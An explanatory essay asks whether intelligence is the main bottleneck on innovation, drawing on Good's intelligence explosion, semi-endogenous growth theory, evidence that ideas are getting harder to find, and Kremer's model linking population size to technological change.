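# Is Intelligence the Main Driver of Innovation? The Case for Rapid Growth from Automated Research

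## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Innovation means finding new products and methods and bringing them into use. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that a lack of intelligence limits the pace of innovation more than a lack of money, equipment or anything else. On that view, machines that supply intelligence cheaply will make technology advance much faster, and economic growth will speed up with it. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued over versions of the claim for more than sixty years, often using the same words to mean different things.

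The belief that progress accelerates is older still. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds it in the work of the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams extrapolated a general "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, but he gave no mechanism for it. He later predicted that the pace of technology would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

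The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture paper for IBM. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

The widely quoted version of the claim comes from Good (1966), *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was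 docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended. No one did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Whether growth runs away depends on how long each generation of machines takes to design, which Good's definition leaves open. Suppose each generation is a tenth more capable than the one before. Progress accelerates without limit if each takes half as long to design as the last, but keeps slowing if each takes twice as long, even though every machine still improves on its maker. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises a similar objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the case for machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported.

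Good's explosion is strictly an explosion in the ability of machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, analyses it as "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses its ability to increase that ability. The claim about innovation also covers science and the wider economy. Its best-known slogan comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In a conversation at Stanford introduced by Michael McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls telling investors in 2010 that the plan was first to "solve intelligence" and then to "use it to solve everything else". The first step meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, define as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He had science and medicine in mind for the second.

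Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, names two scarce inputs, while Hassabis names only one. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress" and adds, in brackets, good governance as a condition.

### The argument in four premises

None of these statements is a complete argument. Spelled out, the reasoning behind them runs roughly as follows:

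1. More intelligence, or better intelligence, yields more ideas.
2. Ideas drive long-run economic growth.
3. AI will supply research intelligence in fast-growing amounts.
4. No other input holds the result back.

Therefore technology and output will accelerate sharply.

An "idea" here is a piece of knowledge, such as a design or a method, that anyone can use without using it up. "Research input" is the amount of effective work that people or machines put into finding ideas, counting both how many work and how well.

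Premise 1 is close to a truism if it means only that more thinking produces at least some new ideas, but the forecast depends on how many. If ten times the research input produced only a tenth more ideas, AI would have to supply an enormous amount of research before the effect was noticeable. The long history of population growth bears on whether more people produce more ideas, and studies of inventors and scientists bear on whether abler people do. Evidence that each new idea takes more research than the last would count against a strong version of the premise, as would evidence that shared knowledge, tools and institutions produced much of the innovation that people credit to intelligence.

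Few economists dispute premise 2, and growth theory explains why. Premise 3, a forecast about machines, is much more disputed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The natural evidence on premise 3 is AI's record in research so far, though a tool can greatly speed up one task without speeding up discovery by nearly as much.

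Premise 4 is the most vulnerable of the four because a single slow, essential input is enough to defeat it. Such inputs could include laboratory experiments, clinical trials, computer chips and electricity. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that even if the number of agents writing software increased a millionfold, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. He sees the question of whether intelligence can explode as fundamentally a question of whether the economy can. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a paper on the Brookings Institution's website, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which physical and intellectual capabilities complement each other, so the gains from adding intelligence alone level off.

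A defender can adopt the weaker premise that nothing else holds research back until growth is already far above today's rate. Growth would still accelerate sharply, but only up to some limit. More intelligence cannot make up for a missing essential input, although a large enough supply of research input might outweigh poor returns under premise 1.

Only premise 3 is mainly about AI, and an expert on neural networks has no special authority on historical questions such as what caused the Industrial Revolution. This fits Fisher and Severini's argument that people disagree about whether AI will transform society more because they hold different views of technological history than because they disagree on technical questions about AI systems.

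### Three meanings of intelligence

"Intelligence" in premise 1 can mean individual cognitive ability, which is one mind's ability to reason, learn and solve problems. This is the everyday sense and the one the word has when it stands alone. But people also speak of adding intelligence to a problem when they put more minds of the same ability on it, and they sometimes use the word for a whole civilisation's capacity to achieve its goals.

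A dispute in Good's 1966 paper illustrates the difference between having abler minds and having more of them. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but replied that an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for about twice the cost. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

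Both men overlooked what would happen if minds were easy to copy. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. If a machine of ordinary ability could be copied in days, the number of minds at work could grow far faster than any population has, even if none of them became more capable.

Even individual ability may not be a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that machines advance along a single line towards and then past the human level. They expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Such a system could outperform every scientist at some parts of research and still need people for the rest.

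The difference between what one mind can do and what a civilisation can do matters most for the forecast. Vinding defines intelligence in two ways, as individual cognitive abilities and as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and notes that the second is much broader. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon, for example, requires metallurgy, factories, fuel and an organisation that can coordinate them, as well as clever people. He uses the two definitions to build two deliberately crude models of progress, which sit at opposite ends of a spectrum.

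In Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of technology, and the limits of human brains are the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass human brains in enough respects, that bottleneck disappears, and the economy might then double in months or weeks.

In Model 2, human ability is one important node in a network of tools, and each generation of tools helps to make the next. Vinding suggests that if combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished from the world in 1950, growth would have stopped until people had rebuilt them, however clever they were. In this model, the network as a whole has been improving itself for centuries, and machines have been surpassing humans at one task after another for decades, beginning with arithmetic. Growth therefore continues roughly on trend, with no moment when a constraint lifts and growth suddenly accelerates. Vinding prefers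 this model, largely on historical grounds.

The two models leave out a combination of views that many economists would find the most interesting. Someone can accept nearly everything in Model 2, including the many bottlenecks and the gradual overtaking of human skills, and still expect very fast growth. If output can buy more machine researchers, and their ideas raise output, growth may accelerate because the number of researchers keeps rising, even if no machine is a genius. Whether it does depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how well the other inputs keep up, and defining intelligence as "individual ability" or "the capacity to achieve goals" doesn't answer either question.

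### What "key driver" can mean

"Driver" is as ambiguous as "intelligence". A key driver of innovation might be a cause without which there would be no innovation, the factor that accounts for the largest share of past growth, or the input whose increase would help innovation most now.

Suppose a restaurant opened with one cook and now has six, all sharing a single stove. It could never have served a meal without a cook, and hiring cooks explains most of the rise in meals served since it opened. But the stove is now so crowded that a seventh cook would add almost nothing, while a second stove would add a great deal. Cooks are the key driver of output in the sense that the restaurant needs them and that they explain most of its growth. They are not the key driver in the sense that adding one more would raise output the most, which is what the owner needs to know when deciding what to buy next.

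Conversely, an input that has barely changed cannot explain much past growth, yet increasing it might still have a large effect. Individual cognitive ability may be such an input, since human brains have changed little over the millennia in which technology changed enormously. This is evidence against brainpower as the explanation of past growth, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if brainpower, or a machine substitute for it, suddenly became abundant.

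Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input, with the others held fixed, its marginal return. Amodei borrows the term in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), where he proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" and asking which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. He is more careful than Good because he treats premise 4 as something to investigate. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has taken up the question in a paper on AI that opens with Amodei's passage.

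The forecast depends on intelligence being a driver in this marginal sense, even for huge increases. Direct evidence for this is scarce. Some countries have doubled their number of researchers, but the supply of research intelligence has never risen a thousandfold within a few years while everything else stayed the same.

### From invention to GDP

The argument's conclusion is about both technology and output, and several steps separate them. An invention is a new device or method that works. It becomes an innovation when people put it to use, which usually requires financing it, manufacturing it, getting permission to sell it and persuading people to change their habits.

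The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes this point in *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* (Arab News). He argues that Henry Ford's achievement with the Model T lay more in how he organised production than in the car's design. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Ford's factories because no blueprint contained what they wanted to learn. Frey's example shows why a count of inventions is a poor measure of innovation, though it does not show that machines could never acquire such know-how.

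Productivity is output per unit of input, such as an hour of work. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. To compare years, statisticians remove the effect of price changes. GDP can rise without any new ideas if people work more hours or firms install more machines. Economists therefore use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, as a closer measure of technology.

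As an example of TFP growth, suppose hours worked grow by 1 per cent in a year and the stock of machines and buildings grows by 4 per cent. With typical weights of two thirds for labour and one third for capital, combined input grows by 2 per cent. If output grows by 3 per cent, TFP growth is the remaining growth of about 1 per cent that extra labour and capital cannot explain.

Economists interpret it as technological progress, but because it is a leftover, it also includes the effects of better management, shifts of workers to more productive firms, and measurement errors. It can also miss real advances. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and the company released them for free. Hassabis said at Stanford that three million researchers use the system. A free database adds almost nothing to GDP directly, so its effect will show up only to the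 extent that it leads to drugs or other products that are sold, or lets firms do the same work at lower cost.

Growth also compounds, because each year's increase adds to the base for the next. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 per cent, a common threshold for "explosive growth" and about ten times the modern world rate, it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade. Neither economy is accelerating in the strict sense, which requires the growth rate to keep rising. Vinding's Model 1 involves much faster growth, with doublings in months or weeks. An economy that doubled every two months would grow by 6,300 per cent a year, so a good case for explosive growth could still fall far short of a case for Model 1.

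## How growth theory turns researchers into growth

Growth theorists trace long-run growth to ideas because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas two farmers cannot drive the same tractor in different fields. Economists call the tractor a rival good and the idea a nonrival one.

Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for a theory of growth that starts from this difference. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then makes 100,000 disks a year in a factory with 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and produced a 30-megabyte disk as a result, doubling all its inputs would have tripled the total storage it made. Economists call this increasing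 returns to scale, and it arises whenever a useful design that took resources to create can be reused at almost no cost.

Romer contrasts a design with a skill, such as the ability to add. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and the skill dies with its owner. Nobody can acquire skills without limit in one lifetime, whereas designs can pile up for centuries. (Software that does research has something of both. Copying it is nearly free, as with a design, but every running copy occupies a computer that can't do anything else in the meantime.)

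The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that income per person depends on the amount of capital per person but on the total stock of ideas. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. If more people search for ideas, everyone can therefore become richer, including those who never search for any. The stock that counts is roughly the world's, since Luxembourg and Singapore also use ideas invented elsewhere.

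### The idea production function

So far this says only that more research makes people richer. To say how much richer, growth theorists use an equation called the idea production function:

growth of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and its growth is a percentage per year. S is research input, and δ (delta) is a constant that makes the units fit. The forecasts about AI depend on the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

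λ measures what happens when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the growth of technology. If it is 0.5, doubling research input raises growth by only about 41 per cent, perhaps because several teams are chasing the same discovery. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology has doubled, and if β is 3, they achieve an eighth of it.

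Old knowledge can still help new researchers when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to technology in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, but the addition is a smaller percentage of a larger total. If β exceeds 1, the absolute additions shrink too. Many papers write the equation for absolute additions and use the exponent φ (phi), which equals 1 − β, so a φ of −2 is equivalent to a β of 3.

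The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate n, and technology at a steady rate g. Then S^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. For growth to be steady, these must cancel out, so λn = βg, and therefore:

g = λn / β

If λ is 1 and β is 3, research input must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent. If research input stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

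The economy normally converges to this rate. When technology grows faster than λn/β, ideas become harder to find faster than research input rises, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) show in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* that there are exceptions in theory. If existing knowledge makes discovery difficult enough, and old knowledge also becomes obsolete, an economy can overshoot its path and then undershoot it, alternating between periods of high and low innovation. They describe the parameter values behind their most complex examples as a theoretical stress test, and did not fit them to data.

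The return to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β. Each doubling of cumulative research input doubles technology r times in the long run. With the values above, r is a third, so doubling technology takes eight times as much cumulative research.

### Romer's version and Jones's

In Romer's 1990 model, β is zero. The right-hand side of the equation then contains only research input, so a country or world with twice as much of it grows faster permanently. Romer concluded that larger markets would lead firms to do more research and would raise the growth rate, not just the level of income.

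Jones objected in 1995 that this did not fit the twentieth century, when the number of researchers in the United States rose greatly while growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) recounts that he explained the mismatch by letting β be positive. Adding researchers then raises the level of technology, and growth is faster while technology catches up with its new path, but the growth rate eventually falls back to λn/β.

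In semi-endogenous growth theory, growth comes from deliberate research, and the long-run rate depends on how fast research input can keep growing. As long as people do the research, that input can't keep growing faster than the population, because the share of the population in research can't rise above 100 per cent.

Romer's assumption is also a knife edge. If β is exactly zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. With the same number of researchers, growth would keep accelerating if β were even slightly negative and would eventually fade if β were slightly positive. Zero might still be roughly right, but assuming it requires good evidence, because small departures from it completely change the long-run forecast.

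### A tenfold rise in research input

The gap between the two versions is easiest to see with a large, sudden increase in research. Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3. Research input then jumps to ten times its former path and keeps growing at 3 per cent a year.

In Romer's version, growth would jump from 1 to 10 per cent and then keep climbing, to more than 13 per cent after ten years, because research input is still rising and nothing offsets it. In Jones's it also starts at 10 per cent, but every advance makes the next one harder. Growth is back to 1 per cent once A³ is ten times what it would otherwise have been, which means that A itself is higher by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15. Solving the equation year by year gives this path:

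| Years after the jump | Growth of technology per year | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.15 |

A tenfold increase in researchers raises growth to 10 per cent or more only temporarily. By Jones's formula for how fast such a boost fades, growth is halfway back to normal after about three years. But the gain in level is permanent and equals roughly 77 years of progress at the old rate.

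If research input doubled every year instead of jumping once, the growth rate of technology would rise to about 15 per cent after five years and 25 per cent after ten. It would then level off at 26 per cent, because technology would multiply each year by the cube root of two, or about 1.26. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, and rapidly, but research input would be growing fast enough to make up for it. For technology to grow by 30 per cent a year, research input would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year.

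Doubling research input every year for ten years would increase it about a thousandfold. If it stopped rising once growth had reached 26 per cent, growth would halve in about a year and a half. Explosive growth under these parameters therefore requires research input to keep rising, and a single large increase in the number of artificial researchers would not be enough. Growth could keep accelerating if better technology led to more researchers, as it does in Michael Kremer's model of population history and might do with AI.

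### Are ideas getting harder to find?

All of these numbers depend on β, and the best-known attempt to measure it is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They mostly calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. If Romer was right that β is zero, research productivity should hold steady as technology advances.

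In the United States as a whole, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been stable or declined. If λ is 1, that implies a β of about 3. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

They also studied particular fields, because an economy-wide average could mislead if research had merely spread over more products. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s into the 2010s, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the beginning.

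Chips are the mildest case in the study, though people often quote the chip figures as proof that ideas are running out. Chip density rose about a millionfold while research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so β is only about 0.2. In corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, so doubling yields would cut research productivity by a factor of roughly 64 to 128. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in data on individual firms and in medicine, where they compared research effort with the years of life saved by lower death rates from cancer and heart disease.

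The spread from 0.2 to 7 matters as much as the average for forecasting the effects of AI. If the whole economy had the β of computer chips, with λ still at 1, a tenfold rise in research input would eventually multiply technology by 100,000 instead of 2.15, and growth would take nearly half a century to fall halfway back to its original rate. Ideas would be getting harder to find in both cases. A positive β therefore rules out Romer's permanent effect, but it does not by itself rule out large gains from extra research.

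### Objections to the measurements

Critics have questioned what Bloom and colleagues count as an idea. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, called it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling had to add as much density as all the previous ones combined, so it is not surprising that it took more people.

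Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantify the objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also show that Bloom et al. are inconsistent, measuring progress in medicine in years of life because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly, but progress in crops in percentages, although yields have risen linearly too.

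This is a good reason not to compare the declines in different fields too closely, and not to read the study as a count of what scientists would call ideas. It is a weaker objection to using β in growth forecasts, because economic growth is a percentage and forecasters need to know whether constant research can sustain constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues say, in a passage that Guzey and colleagues quote, that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Research productivity in medicine still falls when progress is measured in percentages, though by a factor of only about 1.9 on the critics' own calculation.

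A harder problem is that progress often comes from replacing a technology. A study of vacuum tubes might have found steeply falling research productivity just before transistors made them obsolete. Research could become less productive within every existing field while new fields kept opening up, and case studies of old fields would miss this. Bloom and colleagues respond with economy-wide figures, but those rely on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. TFP can fall without any loss of knowledge. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, and Jones attributes this to resources going to the wrong firms.

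Research input is no easier to measure. Jones suspects that official figures undercount it, because they usually leave out work such as starting a new company. If a larger share of inventors went uncounted in the 1930s because they were tinkerers or founders, then research has grown less than measured, and β is lower than 3. It is also unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to include when explaining American growth.

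Even perfect data on steady growth would not determine β on its own. The long-run equation contains only the ratio λ/β, so λ = 1 with β = 3 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1.5 predict the same steady growth. But a sudden tenfold rise in research would at first multiply growth by ten with the first pair and by only about three with the second. The smaller boost would fade more slowly and lift technology to the same final level.

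Other researchers have estimated very different values of β, which Almeida and colleagues review. James Ang and Jakob Madsen used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and found a β close to zero. In their account, growth failed to accelerate because a larger economy has more products, which spreads research more thinly. This would support optimism about AI, since research per product could rise if machines did enough of it. Jones objects that the case studies found falling research productivity within single products, where no such spreading should occur.

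Klüppel and Knott reported in 2023 that β was slightly negative, which by itself would favour rapid growth, but they also estimated λ at about −0.1. Taken literally, the two estimates mean that technology would accelerate with no additional researchers and that adding some would slow it down. Klüppel and Knott blame the way firms and universities organise research, including too much research relative to development. If they are right, reorganising research could do more for growth than expanding it, and adding many machine researchers to the same institutions might achieve little.

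In the United States, research effort rose many times over but growth did not rise. The most natural interpretation is still that β is well above zero, though the exact figure of 3 is much less certain.

### Where American growth came from

If long-run growth depends on population, one might expect population to explain most past growth. It explains surprisingly little of it. GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s, and Jones divides that growth roughly as follows:

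| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| Rising share of workers doing research | 0.7 |
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth, through more researchers | 0.3 |
| Rising share of the population in work | 0.2 |

The figure for education is the easiest to check. Average schooling rose by a little under one year per decade, and each year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by roughly 5 to 7 per cent, so education added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The share of the population in work rose from around 55 to 62 per cent as more women took jobs.

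Better allocation mainly means the decline of barriers that kept able people out of skilled work. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) describes how Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her law school class in 1952 but could find private work only as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 per cent by 2010. The contribution of 0.3 points is a rough estimate, and other work suggests that allocation within manufacturing got worse over time.

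That leaves about one percentage point a year for new ideas. To divide it, Jones assumes that technology rises by a third of a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in research input. Fernald and Jones (2014) found a similar ratio of 0.38 in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, with research growing by 4.2 per cent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61 per cent. With the labour force growing by 1 per cent a year, its growth contributes a third of a point, and the rising share of people doing research contributes the other two thirds. If Jones had assumed two thirds of a per cent instead, the two contributions would be reversed. He calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

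On these figures, more research input accounts for about half of American growth since the 1950s, more than any other single driver. But most of the increase in research input cannot continue indefinitely. The share of workers in research has to stop rising at some point, schooling has already nearly levelled off among young Americans, and barriers to talent can fall only until they are gone. Once these sources run out, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain in Jones's model, and even those would disappear if the population stopped growing. Women in rich countries now have about 1.7 children on average, fewer than the roughly two needed for a stable population.

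Other forces work in the opposite direction. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and many of their potential researchers have only recently had the chance to work at the frontier. Jones also includes AI, because machines that search for ideas could replace the missing people. He is cautious about the size of the effect, partly because electricity, engines and semiconductors automated much work without lifting American growth above its 2 per cent trend, though they may have kept it from falling below that trend.

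### Heads, wages and ability

None of this shows what would happen if researchers became more intelligent. In his accounting, Jones holds researchers' education constant for simplicity, so the contribution from ideas reflects how many people do research. Bloom and colleagues' wage-based method comes a little closer to measuring quality, because it counts a researcher paid twice the going rate as two. But pay only loosely predicts what someone will discover, and dividing spending by an average wage can't show whether the average researcher has become more able over time.

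Romer argued that the right measure of scale is human capital, meaning people's accumulated education and training, and that a large population alone is not enough for growth. This would explain why a huge but poorly educated country might contribute few new ideas. But people acquire this kind of human capital at school and at work, and it is not the same as the ability to reason, so two people with the same degrees can differ widely in what they invent.

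Jones thinks that having better researchers, rather than more of them, could raise growth for a while but probably not forever. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, 20 years make her about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. The gain stops there because the next generation has to start from the beginning. Quality could keep growing exponentially only if a child whose parents knew twice as much also learned twice as much from every hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

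His reasons depend on the length of human life and the way humans learn. A machine researcher would not have to start from scratch, since its makers could copy what the previous version had learned, so his argument does not automatically apply to AI. But the equation doesn't imply the opposite conclusion either. In it, one researcher who is ten times as productive adds as much to S as ten ordinary researchers, and there is no separate term for the laboratories and experiments that either would need. It also doesn't specify how to convert reasoning ability into a number of researchers, so a machine with twice a scientist's reasoning ability might count as 1.1 researchers or as a hundred.

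## Population size and innovation over the long run

For most of history almost nobody worked as a researcher, and new tools and crops came from farmers, craftsmen and hunters. The long record can therefore test premise 1 only in its simplest form, that more people have more ideas. Kremer (1993) made the best-known attempt in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, using estimates of world population that go back a million years.

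### Kremer's feedback loop

Kremer combined two old assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Ten times as many people then produce ten times as many inventions, which everyone can use because ideas are nonrival. The second, from the English economist Thomas Malthus, is that better technology lets the land feed more people, and population grows until income per person returns to its original level. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared pre-industrial societies and found support for this second assumption. Better technology had made the societies more populous but not significantly richer.

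Call the population P, and suppose that landowners' share of output is one third. Land is fixed, so extra people lower output per person, and a 1 per cent improvement in technology can support 3 per cent more people. With everyone counted as a potential inventor, and with λ at 1 and β at zero in the idea production function, the loop takes two lines:

growth of A = δ · P

growth of P = 3 × growth of A = 3δ · P

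When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would fit within 2,000 years. This is called hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the population never reaches infinity.

A real population can't become infinite, so the formula has to fail at some point. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population data and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In the mid-2020s the world population was a little over eight billion.

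### A million years of population growth

If the number of people did not affect invention, population growth should be unrelated to population size. Kremer compared the two over 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When he allowed the growth rate to be proportional to other powers of population, his estimates of the power ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, close to the 1 that his simple model predicts.

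The pattern looks less regular when one averages growth over long periods, as this table does with Kremer's population figures:

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 10,000 BC | 0.125 million | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 4 million | 0.009% |
| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 7 million | 0.08% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 million | 0.07% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 545 million | 0.25% |
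| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million | 0.6% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1,625 million | 1.0% |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3,019 million | 1.9% |

The population growth rate rose enormously over the million years as a whole. But it was no higher in the 1,600 years after AD 1 than before, even though there were 24 times as many people in AD 1 as in 4000 BC. Kremer points to disasters such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, and the fall in China's population from 115 million to 86 million in the century of the Mongol conquests. When he gives longer periods more weight, he finds a significant link between population size and growth at every date after 4000 BC. Still, 1,600 years is a long time for disasters to hide the effect of a larger population.

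Technology might also have accelerated because each invention led to others, regardless of how many people were alive. Kremer calculates that this could explain the population figures only if doubling the level of technology made it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise.

### Five regions cut off by rising seas

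Kremer's other test doesn't depend on world totals. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges that had joined several parts of the world. People on each side had similar technology and, Kremer assumes, populations in proportion to their land. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster until Columbus's voyage ended their isolation. The figures for about 1500 are:

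| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the chance of the first four regions coming out in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

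Those odds assume that every order was equally likely, which overstates the support for the theory. A large landmass has more inventors, but it also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, more kinds of climate, and more neighbouring societies to copy. Kremer ranks the regions by their size before farming began, so the order can't simply reflect the larger populations that farming later supported. But size may still have made farming more likely for reasons other than the number of inventors. Five regions are too few to separate these causes. The difference matters for AI because a million copies of a program would add minds without adding new crops or independent societies.

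The test is also weak evidence for the size of the effect. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needs each billion people to add about 3.3 percentage points to annual population growth, more than six times the figure from his world data. Even then, he predicts less than a sixth of the density that his source gives for the Americas. Raising the 3.3 by just 1 per cent would make the Old World's predicted population infinite before 1500. Kremer calls his assumptions "heroic", and the ranking is much better evidence than the numbers.

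### Guesswork in the ancient figures

Most of Kremer's population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) argues that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 per cent of countries the same population growth between AD 1 and 1000, and they defended their world total for AD 1 partly by arguing that it fitted an exponential curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) writes that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

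Kremer anticipated part of this. He argued that random errors would bias the results against his theory, because a population that historians underestimate will seem to grow unusually fast afterwards. An atlas that assumed exponential growth would also bias them against it. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but that agreement is weak evidence because McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones. Guinnane also found that they often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that better farming meant more people, they built half of Kremer's loop into the data. Ashraf and Galor's comparison uses the same atlas, so it is not independent support.

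In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano shows that the evidence for accelerating population growth depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of population in the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have been slower before the year 0. But if there were more people in the year 0 than the atlas claims, and their number only doubled by 1500, the same rate gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period. Kremer's figures imply about a fortyfold increase, so most of the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano still thinks continuous acceleration is the better guess, mainly because it is simpler and fits what happened after 1500.

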